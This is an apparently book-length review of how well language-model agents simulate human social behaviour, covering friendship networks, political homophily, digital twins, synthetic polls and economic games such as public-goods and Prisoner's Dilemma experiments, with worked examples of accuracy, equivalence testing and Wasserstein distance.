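Some agents were still much more popular than others, so the result didn't depend on showing agents the counts. An early version of the audit also plotted how many agents had at least a given number of friends, using logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line. In a power law, very popular members are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. The line fitted the new design better than the original one ($R^2$ of 0.93 against 0.56), and its slope was closer to the value for Twitter. A good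 fit is weak evidence for a power law, since other curves can look nearly straight over a short range. The later version of the audit uses a formal test instead.

The order of arrival also creates some inequality. If every newcomer chose three members at random, the tenth agent to arrive would have about 13 friends on average and the 290th about 3. The important comparison is therefore with random choice, which would show how much the conversations add. Twitter is an odd benchmark because its users don't have to talk to 299 people before choosing three to follow.

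### Friends of the same party

In research on networks, homophily usually means that people tend to form ties with others who resemble them. Language models reproduce this tendency and often exaggerate it for politics. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) compared generated networks with the levels of political homophily that earlier studies had measured online and offline. Two of its methods for generating networks consistently produced more homophily than those studies had found. One of the earlier studies may have overstated homophily on Twitter, in which case the models were even further off.

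The method used to generate a network also affects which traits most influence agents' choice of friends. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026), political affiliation was usually the strongest influence under three of the four methods. Under the fourth, in which the model writes the whole network at once, age was the strongest influence in three of the four cultures tested. Gender mattered least, and in one condition same-gender ties were only about 6% more common than expected by chance.

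Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, checked networks generated by language models against data on individual people. They built 100 personas from respondents to a US election survey, using each respondent's age, gender, race, education, state, religion and 2020 vote. Five open-weight models then chose friends for each persona, either by judging the others one at a time or by picking from lists of 5 to 50 candidates. Two personas counted as friends only if each chose the other.

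Of the 1,000 resulting networks, 332 fell within the range of 57 real friendship networks on all five measures, such as how many friends people have and how often those friends know each other. None of the networks made with lists of five did so, compared with 80% of those made with lists of 50. Longer lists led the models to choose fewer friends, and every network with a realistic average number of friends was also realistic on the other four measures. Much of the networks' realism therefore came from a formatting choice that happened to produce the right number of friendships.

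The survey also asked respondents how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Tonin and colleagues converted each persona's chosen friends to the same scale. The two Llama models and the larger Qwen model gave personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. For Llama 3.1 70B, the errors exceeded one point in both directions. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model mainly gave personas too few Republican friends, even when the personas were Republicans.

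This comparison is rough in places. A persona with 2 Republicans among 20 friends has a share of 10%, which the conversion counts as "none of them", although a real person with two such friends would be unlikely to give that answer. This makes cross-party friendships look rarer in the simulation than they are. The survey question also includes family, whom people don't choose, and the personas pick from a national pool while real people mostly meet their neighbours. These problems could account for some of the missing cross-party ties, but they don't explain why the models made such different errors under the same conversion.

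A network can also have a realistic overall structure while misrepresenting individual people's connections. Tonin and colleagues compared pairs of networks from the same model with almost the same overall level of political sorting. With the smaller Qwen model, several measures of the same personas' exposure to a party differed by about one point on average between the two networks, even when both had passed all five structural tests. With Llama 3.1 70B, the differences were fairly small for Democrats and Republicans. In a study of how news spreads, if a simulated Democrat has hardly any Republican friends, a story will seldom cross party lines, and the researcher may report an echo chamber that the friendship prompt created.

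### Trust and quarrels over time

These networks show who becomes friends, but much less about how friendships last or end. Tonin and colleagues acknowledge that they treat friendship as a single decision. In the network-growth experiment, agents never lose a friend. Cisneros-Velarde's agents can change their minds every round, but they have no memory, so they treat an enemy who turns friendly exactly like someone who has been loyal from the start.

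Many suspect that language-model agents are too agreeable to break off a friendship. Isabella in Smallville rarely refused anything, and the Llama models drifted towards universal friendship. Zhang and colleagues' first agents hardly changed their ties, but they also repeated almost everything else they did, so inertia explains their behaviour at least as well as agreeableness does.

Results from Mistral 7B suggest that agreeableness is not a fixed trait of a model. In Cisneros-Velarde's triads, it produced more mutual hostility than any other model. But when Tonin and colleagues asked a slightly later version about possible friends one at a time, it accepted nearly everyone. This is probably because Cisneros-Velarde's prompt presents existing likes and dislikes and asks for a judgment, while Tonin's describes a stranger and gives no reason to refuse. A direct test would give agents a serious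 reason to end a friendship, such as Marta's, and compare how many do so with how many people do in the same situation.

Few simulations seem to make relationships their main subject. *The PIMMUR Principles* sorted published simulations by topic and placed 57 under changes of opinion but only 8 in the category for emotion, relationships and social support, which covers how relationships form and end.

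To check how simulated relationships change over time, researchers would need repeated surveys of the same real group that record which ties appeared, ended and resumed between surveys. They would also need to know how much time each simulated round represents. Cisneros-Velarde found that initially balanced triads kept all their ties unchanged for ten rounds in 47% of cases with Llama 3 70B, 17% with Llama 3 8B and 84% with Mistral. These results can't show which model comes closest to real friendships, because a round in that experiment could represent an afternoon or a year.

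## Do individual agents match individual people?

In the friendship networks built from survey respondents, a model could get the shape of the network right and still choose the wrong friends for a particular person. Mistakes about individuals are easier to study before the agents interact. A researcher gives the model information about a real person, asks it questions that the person has answered separately, and compares the answers. An agent that represents one real person is called a digital twin, and a set of simulated respondents that stands in for an opinion poll is called a synthetic survey sample.

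### A thousand interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an agent for each of 1,052 American adults. Unlike the agents in the Smallville study, which Joon Sung Park also led, these have no town and never meet. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which began by asking for their life story and improvised follow-up questions. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

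Each agent is just a prompt containing information about the person, up to four questions and an instruction to answer them as that person would. The researchers first used GPT-4o and have since redone the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview, which left 150.

| Information in the prompt | Answers that match the person's | Divided by people's own consistency |
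|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

The last column allows for the fact that people don't always agree with themselves. After two weeks, participants gave the same answer to only 79.5% of the questions. Park and colleagues therefore define

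$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{agent's accuracy}}{\text{person's own consistency}}$$

Suppose Ruth and Omar each answer 150 questions twice. Ruth repeats 135 of her answers (90%) and Omar repeats 105 of his (70%). If each person's agent matches 105 of their first answers, both agents have a raw accuracy of 70%. Normalised accuracy divides this by the person's consistency, which gives 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 for Ruth's agent and 0.70 / 0.70 = 1.00 for Omar's. Omar's agent scores higher because Omar is less consistent. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.89, while dividing the average accuracy by the average consistency gives 0.88. The table uses the second method, so its values may differ slightly from an average of individual ratios.

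Giving everyone the most common answer to each question matches 59.3% of the answers, a normalised accuracy of 0.75, without using any information about individuals. A score of 0.92 therefore does not mean 92% of the way to a perfect copy. Measured from that baseline, agents given demographic facts cover about a twentieth of the distance to people's own consistency, agents given the interview cover half, and agents given both the interview and survey answers cover two thirds.

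Scores can also exceed 1.00. If Omar has an 80% chance of saying yes each time he is asked a question, regardless of his mood, two of his answers will agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. An agent that always says yes will match him 80% of the time and score $0.80 / 0.68 \approx 1.18$.

The interviews helped partly because they stated the answer to about one question in ten, even after the near-duplicates were removed, and gave the model a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of this information must be repeated or easy to guess, because deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

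### Choices that cost money

The interviews didn't help the agents match people's choices in the economic games. In one of these, the dictator game, a participant receives $5 and decides how much to give to another participant, who has no say. The other games involve trust and cooperation. Park and colleagues converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the agents' choices were from those of the people they represented.

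Random guesses were off by 0.39 on average, and predicting the group's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The agents were off by 0.27 with demographic facts alone, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with both the interview and the survey answers. People who played again two weeks later differed from their first choices by only 0.21, so their behavior had some stability that agents could predict.

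The agents' choices were also closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. In the office rumour, Ivo's decision whether to keep Marta's secret is more like one of these games than a survey question, because keeping quiet means giving up a good story at lunch. What he tells an interviewer about loyalty may therefore be a poor guide to what he does.

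### Twins that face new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), reports a much weaker resemblance between agents and people. They used an existing group of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with one person's complete answers in the prompt, about 128,000 characters. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers compared 164 outcomes.

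Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores $1 - 1/6 = 0.83$. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's, and 0 if there is no such relation.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
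|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given the full set of answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The full answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The researchers also tried newer models (GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro), but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down.

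The twins also knew too much. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge where their human counterparts made mistakes.

### How accuracy can hide the differences between people

An accuracy of 0.75 sounds respectable next to a correlation of 0.2. An invented example shows how a twin can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose our five colleagues rate their trust in management from 1 to 7, and three different models try to predict their answers:

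| | Marta | Ivo | Lena | Ruth | Omar | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | | |
| Same answer for everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | none |
| Right order, one point too high | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Right spread, wrong people | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Answering 4 for everyone is never far off, because 4 is in the middle, but it doesn't show who trusts management. The second model ranks the colleagues perfectly but gains only 0.03 in accuracy. The third has exactly the right average and the right amount of disagreement, so it would look like a realistic office, yet it is the least accurate of the three. This accuracy measure favours twins whose answers stay near the middle, and penalises variety unless the model assigns it to the right people.

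The twin study had a similar result on one question, about feeling a lack of control. When Peng and colleagues replaced the demographic facts with a person's full answers, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

To predict which colleague will leak a secret, a researcher needs twins that differ from each other as the real people do. A pollster may need only an accurate average, but the twins' average answer was also off, by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten real people would be roughly as accurate.

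The interview-based agents seem to do far better, with a correlation of 0.86 on the personality test. Park and colleagues calculated this correlation within each person, across the five traits. A generic profile will correlate well with almost anyone's on this measure, because most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. Agents given only demographic facts reached 0.73, although their average error was no smaller than the error from giving everyone the average score.

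The rest of the difference between the two studies probably has to do with how close the new questions were to the information the model had been given about each person. When Park and colleagues asked an agent about sex before marriage, its prompt could include the person's answer about sex between young teenagers. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about subjects that their participants' earlier answers didn't cover. The studies also used different models, but trying newer ones changed the twins' results little.

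A third study had similar results. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers from MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and housing. The best accuracy was 77.6% for inferring participants' current beliefs, but 68.6% for predicting their answers in new hypothetical situations. Participants were 85.7% consistent with themselves over two weeks.

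### Polls without people

Errors in simulating individuals often don't cancel out across a poll, so they can distort its results. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used digital twins to produce synthetic surveys and compared them with high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

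In tests by Verasight, a survey company, accuracy depended heavily on the question. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters publish Trump's approval rating constantly, so a model may have absorbed the result from its training text. If so, synthetic polls would be most accurate on questions that real polls have already answered.

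Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared synthetic answers with those of 2,000 adults, using questions submitted by people in the polling industry. The synthetic answers failed to reproduce the human pattern on non-political questions too. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, switching to GPT-5 and adding information about respondents' attitudes and voting didn't reliably help, and one estimate of immigration attitudes was off by 11.3 points.

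Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in these results. After the interview study began, Park and two of his colleagues co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, which gives them an opposing interest. Pew's finding is useful partly because it supports Verasight's.

### Too much agreement within groups, too little between them

In test after test, simulated members of a group agree with each other too much, and the groups differ from each other too much. Both errors can arise from a model making its best guess.

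Suppose 60% of a company's older employees want a quiet office, but only 40% of the younger ones do. A model that has to predict a single answer for each employee from age alone will predict yes for every older employee and no for every younger one. This widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 100 and removes all disagreement within each group.

These answers are right 60% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible from age alone. If the model instead drew its answers at random in the true proportions, both groups would look realistic, but the answers would be right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. The stereotyped answers therefore score higher on an accuracy test, even though they are less realistic. A researcher who needs a realistic population could get the probability of each answer from the model and draw from those probabilities, though this wouldn't identify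 which older employees like noise.

The twins show the first error clearly. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Despite their detailed prompts, the twins mostly resembled generic members of their demographic groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's, by 0.175 from those of a model given no personal information, and by 0.132 from those of a model given only demographic facts.

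Park and colleagues found the second error in agents built from demographic facts. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants but 0.57 among these agents. If such agents split into two political camps during a discussion, most of the split may come from their personas rather than the discussion. Too little variety among agents also matters when they play games in networks, where a few unusual people can change what everyone else does.

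Best guessing is only part of the explanation, because models also represent some groups better than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They suspect both the training text, which contains more writing by some groups than others, and a later stage of training, in which developers adjust the model towards replies that human raters prefer. *AI-generated survey data*, a guide for researchers, advises against using models that have had this later training, because models without it represent American opinion better. But these studies of agents and twins didn't compare the same model before and after each stage, so they can't show how much each stage contributes.

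The persona prompt adds to the problem. In the interview study, the demographic version gives the person's ideology, party, race, sex and age in one short sentence each, starting with ideology. The model has no other information about the person, so it has to answer from these labels. Party loyalty influences real people too, but having a brother in prison or a bad experience with a hospital can matter more.

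Models differ in how much they narrow the range of answers. With demographic prompts, the older GPT-4o showed little of the narrowing seen in Claude Opus 5.5, so the problem doesn't necessarily fade as models improve. The direction of political errors also varies. Pew Research Center says studies have found Republican views harder to simulate than Democratic ones, but Park and colleagues measured almost no overall lean to the left or right.

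Even a model without a lean can misrepresent a group's views. Futurism describes a test in which GPT-4o mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 percentage points. Most Black Americans do disapprove of him, so the direction was right, but a campaign that relied on the figure would ignore many people it could persuade.

### What richer data and further training can fix

The best evidence that personal data reduces these errors comes from the interview study. Adding the interview and survey answers to the prompt made the agents more varied and less partisan:

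| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Across eight such measures, the richer prompts closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic agents and people. The last row comes from five psychology experiments, in which the agents still reacted almost five times as strongly as people. Part of this difference again comes from the agents' narrow range of answers. The usual measure of an effect divides the difference between two conditions by the spread within them, so too little spread makes the effect look too large.

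The agents also became more individual. Those with only demographic facts agreed with a completely generic agent 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time. Those with the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic agent 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

Park and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on other participants' interviews and answers. Its accuracy on the social survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. It closed a median of 69% of the gap. A version fine-tuned on demographic facts alone reached only 62.2%, so both the training and the personal detail mattered. Neither helped much with the economic games, where the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer and erred towards generosity instead of selfishness.

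However, a standard statistical method did about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. Decision trees trained on participants' demographic facts and survey answers reached 72.6%, compared with 72.8% for Claude with the interview and survey answers. Like the fine-tuned model, the trees need other people's answers to the question they predict. If a researcher already has those answers, a language model adds little. A language model would be most useful for questions nobody has asked yet, but digital twins did worst on those.

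Training on human behaviour in general has helped less with new questions. Peng and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on the results of many psychology experiments, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their participants' earlier answers, but this version did no better than the ordinary one.

More text about a person doesn't always make an agent more accurate. Peng and colleagues' digital twins did about as well with a summary a tenth as long as the full text. In the MIT study, adding an interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy in new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%, but Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the interviews got longer.

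An easier remedy is to tell the agents to be less rational. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models against 15 published studies of how people protect their data. The models averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100, and newer ones didn't reliably do better. When the prompt told agents to reason imperfectly and weigh privacy against convenience, some scored above 95 on tests of behaviour.

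But a score above 95 may not mean that the agents behaved like people. The printed formula for these tests uses the ratio of how often agents do something in one condition to how often they do it in the other. If 70% of agents reveal something on a casual website and 50% do so on a formal one, the ratio is 1.4 and the score is about 54. A score of 95 requires a ratio of about 63. The formula doesn't include the ratio from the human study, so agents that overreact get higher scores.

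Huxiu reports that on healthcare questions in the MIT study, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's attitude would change only 49.4% of the time, though when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. The sample is small and GPT-4o is an old model, but the first figure may be the most worrying result for a simulated society. An agent in a group has to judge whether its attitude would change every time someone speaks to it, and what it says next becomes part of another agent's prompt.

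## Do groups of agents match groups of people?

When models simulate a group discussion, an error about one person can spread to the rest. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a single step of such a discussion in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On each topic, participants read three Reddit comments and then gave their view again. Six language models received each participant's first answer, demographic facts and personality scores, and predicted the second answer.

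Five of the six models did well by a common standard, because their predictions weren't significantly too high or too low on average. GPT-5 Mini had an average error of only 0.01 points, but this was because its high and low guesses cancelled out. It missed the typical participant's answer by 0.82 points, the second-worst result of the six.

All six models also got the spread of opinions wrong, mostly by giving too many neutral answers. People kept their original view more often than the models did, but moved further when they changed it. When the models also had to guess a participant's first answer, they failed altogether to predict the second. In a simulation with many rounds, only the first round can start from real opinions. Pohl and colleagues therefore warn of "simulation drift", in which the agents' opinions move away from realistic ones and make each later round less reliable.

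A group of agents can match people in one respect and differ in another, so researchers compare them in several ways:

| Comparison | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | How much the group cooperates overall | When people cooperate, and which people |
| Trajectory | How the average changes from round to round | Differences between individuals |
| Distribution | How many people cooperate rarely, sometimes or nearly always | Why they do it |
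| Decision rule | How a person's choice depends on what others just did | Behaviour in situations that never came up |

### How close is close enough?

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that agents and people are the same. A small, noisy study rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, even if it is false, so agents tend to appear more human when researchers do fewer runs.

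An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the agents. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would still be acceptable, and the agents pass only if the data rule out anything larger:

$$\text{CI}_{90\%}(\bar{y} - \theta) \subseteq [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the agents' average, $\theta$ is the human figure and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference between them. The whole 90% confidence interval for $\bar{y} - \theta$ has to fit between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

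In a public-goods game, each of four players gets 20 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so contributing one point gives the group 1.6 points but leaves the giver 0.6 points worse off. People contribute about half their points in the first round. Suppose we accept a difference of up to 0.10 between the fractions that agents and people contribute. Over 30 runs, Mistral 7B agents contributed an average of 0.54 of their points, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The interval for the difference runs from about 0.015 to 0.065, so the agents pass. With an ordinary significance test, the same agents would differ significantly from people ($p \approx 0.01$).

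With only three runs and the same average and spread, the interval would extend from −0.095 to 0.175. The agents would then fail the equivalence test, even though the ordinary test would show no significant difference.

### Twelve small models in classic experiments

The Mistral figures come from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which presents Raad Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark. He chose five kinds of game with well-documented human results and ran them with twelve open-weight models. He published his margins a few hours before the first run, so he couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

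Besides the public-goods game, SILICA includes a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. It also includes several one-shot bargaining games, such as the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. In the naming game, 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to agree on a shared name. In the fifth game, players request an amount of money.

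| Measure | Human figure | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | 50% contributed | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, tenth round | 15% contributed | 0 of 11 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 20% to 50% cooperation | 0 of 12 |
| Average ultimatum offer | 40% of the money | 1 of 12 |
| Average gift in the dictator game | 28% of the money | 0 of 12 |
| Group settles on a name | Always | 10 of 12, in most runs |

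The first-round match is less impressive than it looks, because half is also the obvious number to pick. Qwen3-14B contributed half in the first and last rounds with no measurable variation between runs, whereas groups of people would vary. Qwen2.5-7B contributed 40% and passed exactly at the edge of the margin. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also uses the first round of a public-goods game, to compare it with a one-shot guessing game before players can learn from each other. This suits a comparison between the games but leaves out the rounds where SILICA's agents failed to match people.

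People usually contribute less as a public-goods game goes on. In SILICA, seven of the eleven models contributed more as the game went on, and three ended exactly where they started. Only Qwen3-32B contributed less. It started at 15%, which is where people finish, and fell to zero.

Bin Tareaf also ran much simpler, classic agents that follow a written rule called conditional cooperation, under which a player gives more if the others gave more. These agents reproduced the decline, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%. Such a rule produces a decline if players give slightly less than the others did. For example, if everyone gave four fifths of the previous round's average, contributions would drop from 48% to about 6% by the tenth round. Another classic agent, which learns to repeat choices that have worked well, cooperated 42% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is within the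 human range. Ten of the twelve language models cooperated at least 73% of the time, and the other two at most 7%.

Some agents also reacted to punishment differently from people. In one version of the public-goods game, players could pay to take points from each other after seeing what everyone gave. This option raised contributions in the human experiment that SILICA uses for comparison. It lowered them in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 53 percentage points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. A researcher who used these agents to test a system of fines might conclude that fines make people less generous.

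The naming game came closest to the human results, though the agents often agreed because the model was already biased toward one name. People abandon an established name once a committed minority of 21% to 25% uses another. Groups of agents switched at 20% with two models and needed at least 30% with five others. SILICA counts none of these as a match, but one agent is about 4% of a group of 24, so the two that switched at 20% missed the human range by less than one agent.

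The human figures are rough. Most are single averages, and they come overwhelmingly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel. A model could match them perfectly and still predict poorly how people elsewhere behave. Bin Tareaf also used only models that fit on one consumer graphics card, so his results don't show how larger models would behave.

### Do newer models do better?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial-scale models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These are models a company might use to run many agents at once, so they are more capable than most of SILICA's models but not the strongest available.

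In their game, six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and every round each player contributes nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. Players keep their leftover units if the group's contributions add up to at least 120. If the group falls short, everyone loses their remaining units with a probability that the researchers set. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

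The risk should matter a great deal. A group that meets the target keeps 20 units per player on average, while a group that contributes nothing keeps 36 at a 10% risk and 4 at a 90% risk. In the original human experiment, half the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%.

Four of the five models contributed close to an equal share at every risk above zero. Groups of Gemini agents reached the target in every game, including those with no risk. Groups of Grok 4.20 agents also always reached it, but kept contributing afterward. Qwen3-235B contributed steadily for nine rounds and then usually stopped, so its groups reached the target only 2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing when there was no risk, but otherwise contributed nearly the same amount whether the risk was small or large.

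The prompt explains part of this. It used the term "climate account" for the pool and the word "must" for reaching the target, and it gave players no objective. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed much less at zero risk. But under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at a 10% risk and an equal share at 90%. When asked separately, three models could usually identify which choice paid better at a given risk, but this knowledge hardly affected their play.

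Huynh and colleagues aimed to study AI agents rather than imitate people, and their comparison with people rests on one earlier experiment. Their results still suggest that the problem isn't limited to small models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar excess of cooperation in open models over 100 rounds. When partners changed throughout the game, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several models more than 80%.

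### Measuring the distance between two groups

To check whether a group contains the right mix of people, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's values would have to move to match the other's. With two groups of equal size, we can sort the values in each from lowest to highest, pair them up and average the gaps:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |x_{(k)} - y_{(k)}|$$

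Suppose five colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma for many rounds, and we record how often each cooperates. Two invented groups of agents have the same average:

| | How often each one cooperates | Average | Distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.4 | |
| Identical agents | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Varied agents | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

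The gaps for the identical agents are 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.20. The distance doesn't depend on which agent represents which person. If Omar's agent behaved exactly like Marta and Marta's exactly like Omar, the distance would still be zero.

SILICA uses this measure for its money-request game. Two players each ask for 11 to 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. People most often choose 17. Qwen3-32B was the closest model, with a distance of 0.062 of the scale, so its requests would have to move by an average of 0.56 points to match the human ones. Qwen3-4B's would have to move by an average of 5.7 points.

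### A Prisoner's Dilemma on a network

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people in all four ways. They used agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that applied to all their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each, and two who both defected earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing.

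Some players were placed on a lattice, a regular grid of 625 positions with four neighbours each. Others were in an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a control version, the program changed the connections between players every round. Before each choice, agents saw what their neighbours had done and earned in the previous round. The prompt labelled the choices "green" and "brown" to make the famous game harder to recognise, and described the agents' neighbours as human.

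The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice. The models cooperated at very different rates, and the researchers chose a version of Llama 4 because it came closest to the human average. Its average on the lattice is therefore a weak test, since they had picked it for that. The table shows how often individuals cooperated over the whole game:

| Network | People: average | Agents: average | People: standard deviation | Agents: standard deviation |
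|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

As with people, cooperation among the agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it was similar on the two fixed networks. The average levels for agents and people were only roughly alike, though. On the lattice, they differed by nearly 8 percentage points, a gap that could pass an equivalence test with a ten-point margin but not one with a five-point margin.

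The difference in spread is much larger. Some people on the lattice cooperated often and others hardly at all, while the agents all cooperated at fairly similar rates. If every agent had simply had a 29% chance of cooperating in each round, their rates over 50 rounds would have had a standard deviation of about 0.064, close to the actual 0.069, so most of the variation between agents could be luck. Giving the agents short backstories or different amounts of randomness didn't noticeably help, and agents using the second-best model, Qwen3-32B, also varied too little.

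Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated coins set to the human average. On the lattice with changing neighbours, the coins came closer to the human distribution than the agents did, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.125 against 0.136. On the uneven network with changing neighbours, the agents came closer, at 0.109 against 0.126 for the coins.

On the fixed uneven network, the coins again did better, with a distance of 0.074 against the agents' 0.091. The agents' spread was nearly right, but they cooperated too little overall. Their average was 0.091 too low, which equals the entire distance. The researchers instead take the result as a sign that the agents lacked human variety. A single distance can't separate an error in the average from an error in the spread, so researchers should report both alongside it.

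Agents differed most from people in their decision rules. People in the experiment were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just cooperated, and their choice also depended on their own previous move. Agents often reacted more strongly to their neighbours than people did. On the lattice, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more neighbours cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again typically differed from the human probability by about 0.4.

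Some people in the original experiment seemed to choose at random, so the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with players that chose by a fair coin toss. On the uneven network, the correlation between the simulated and human curves rose from 0.62 to 0.74. On the lattice, the typical error after cooperation fell from about 0.40 to 0.26, which is still a large mismatch.

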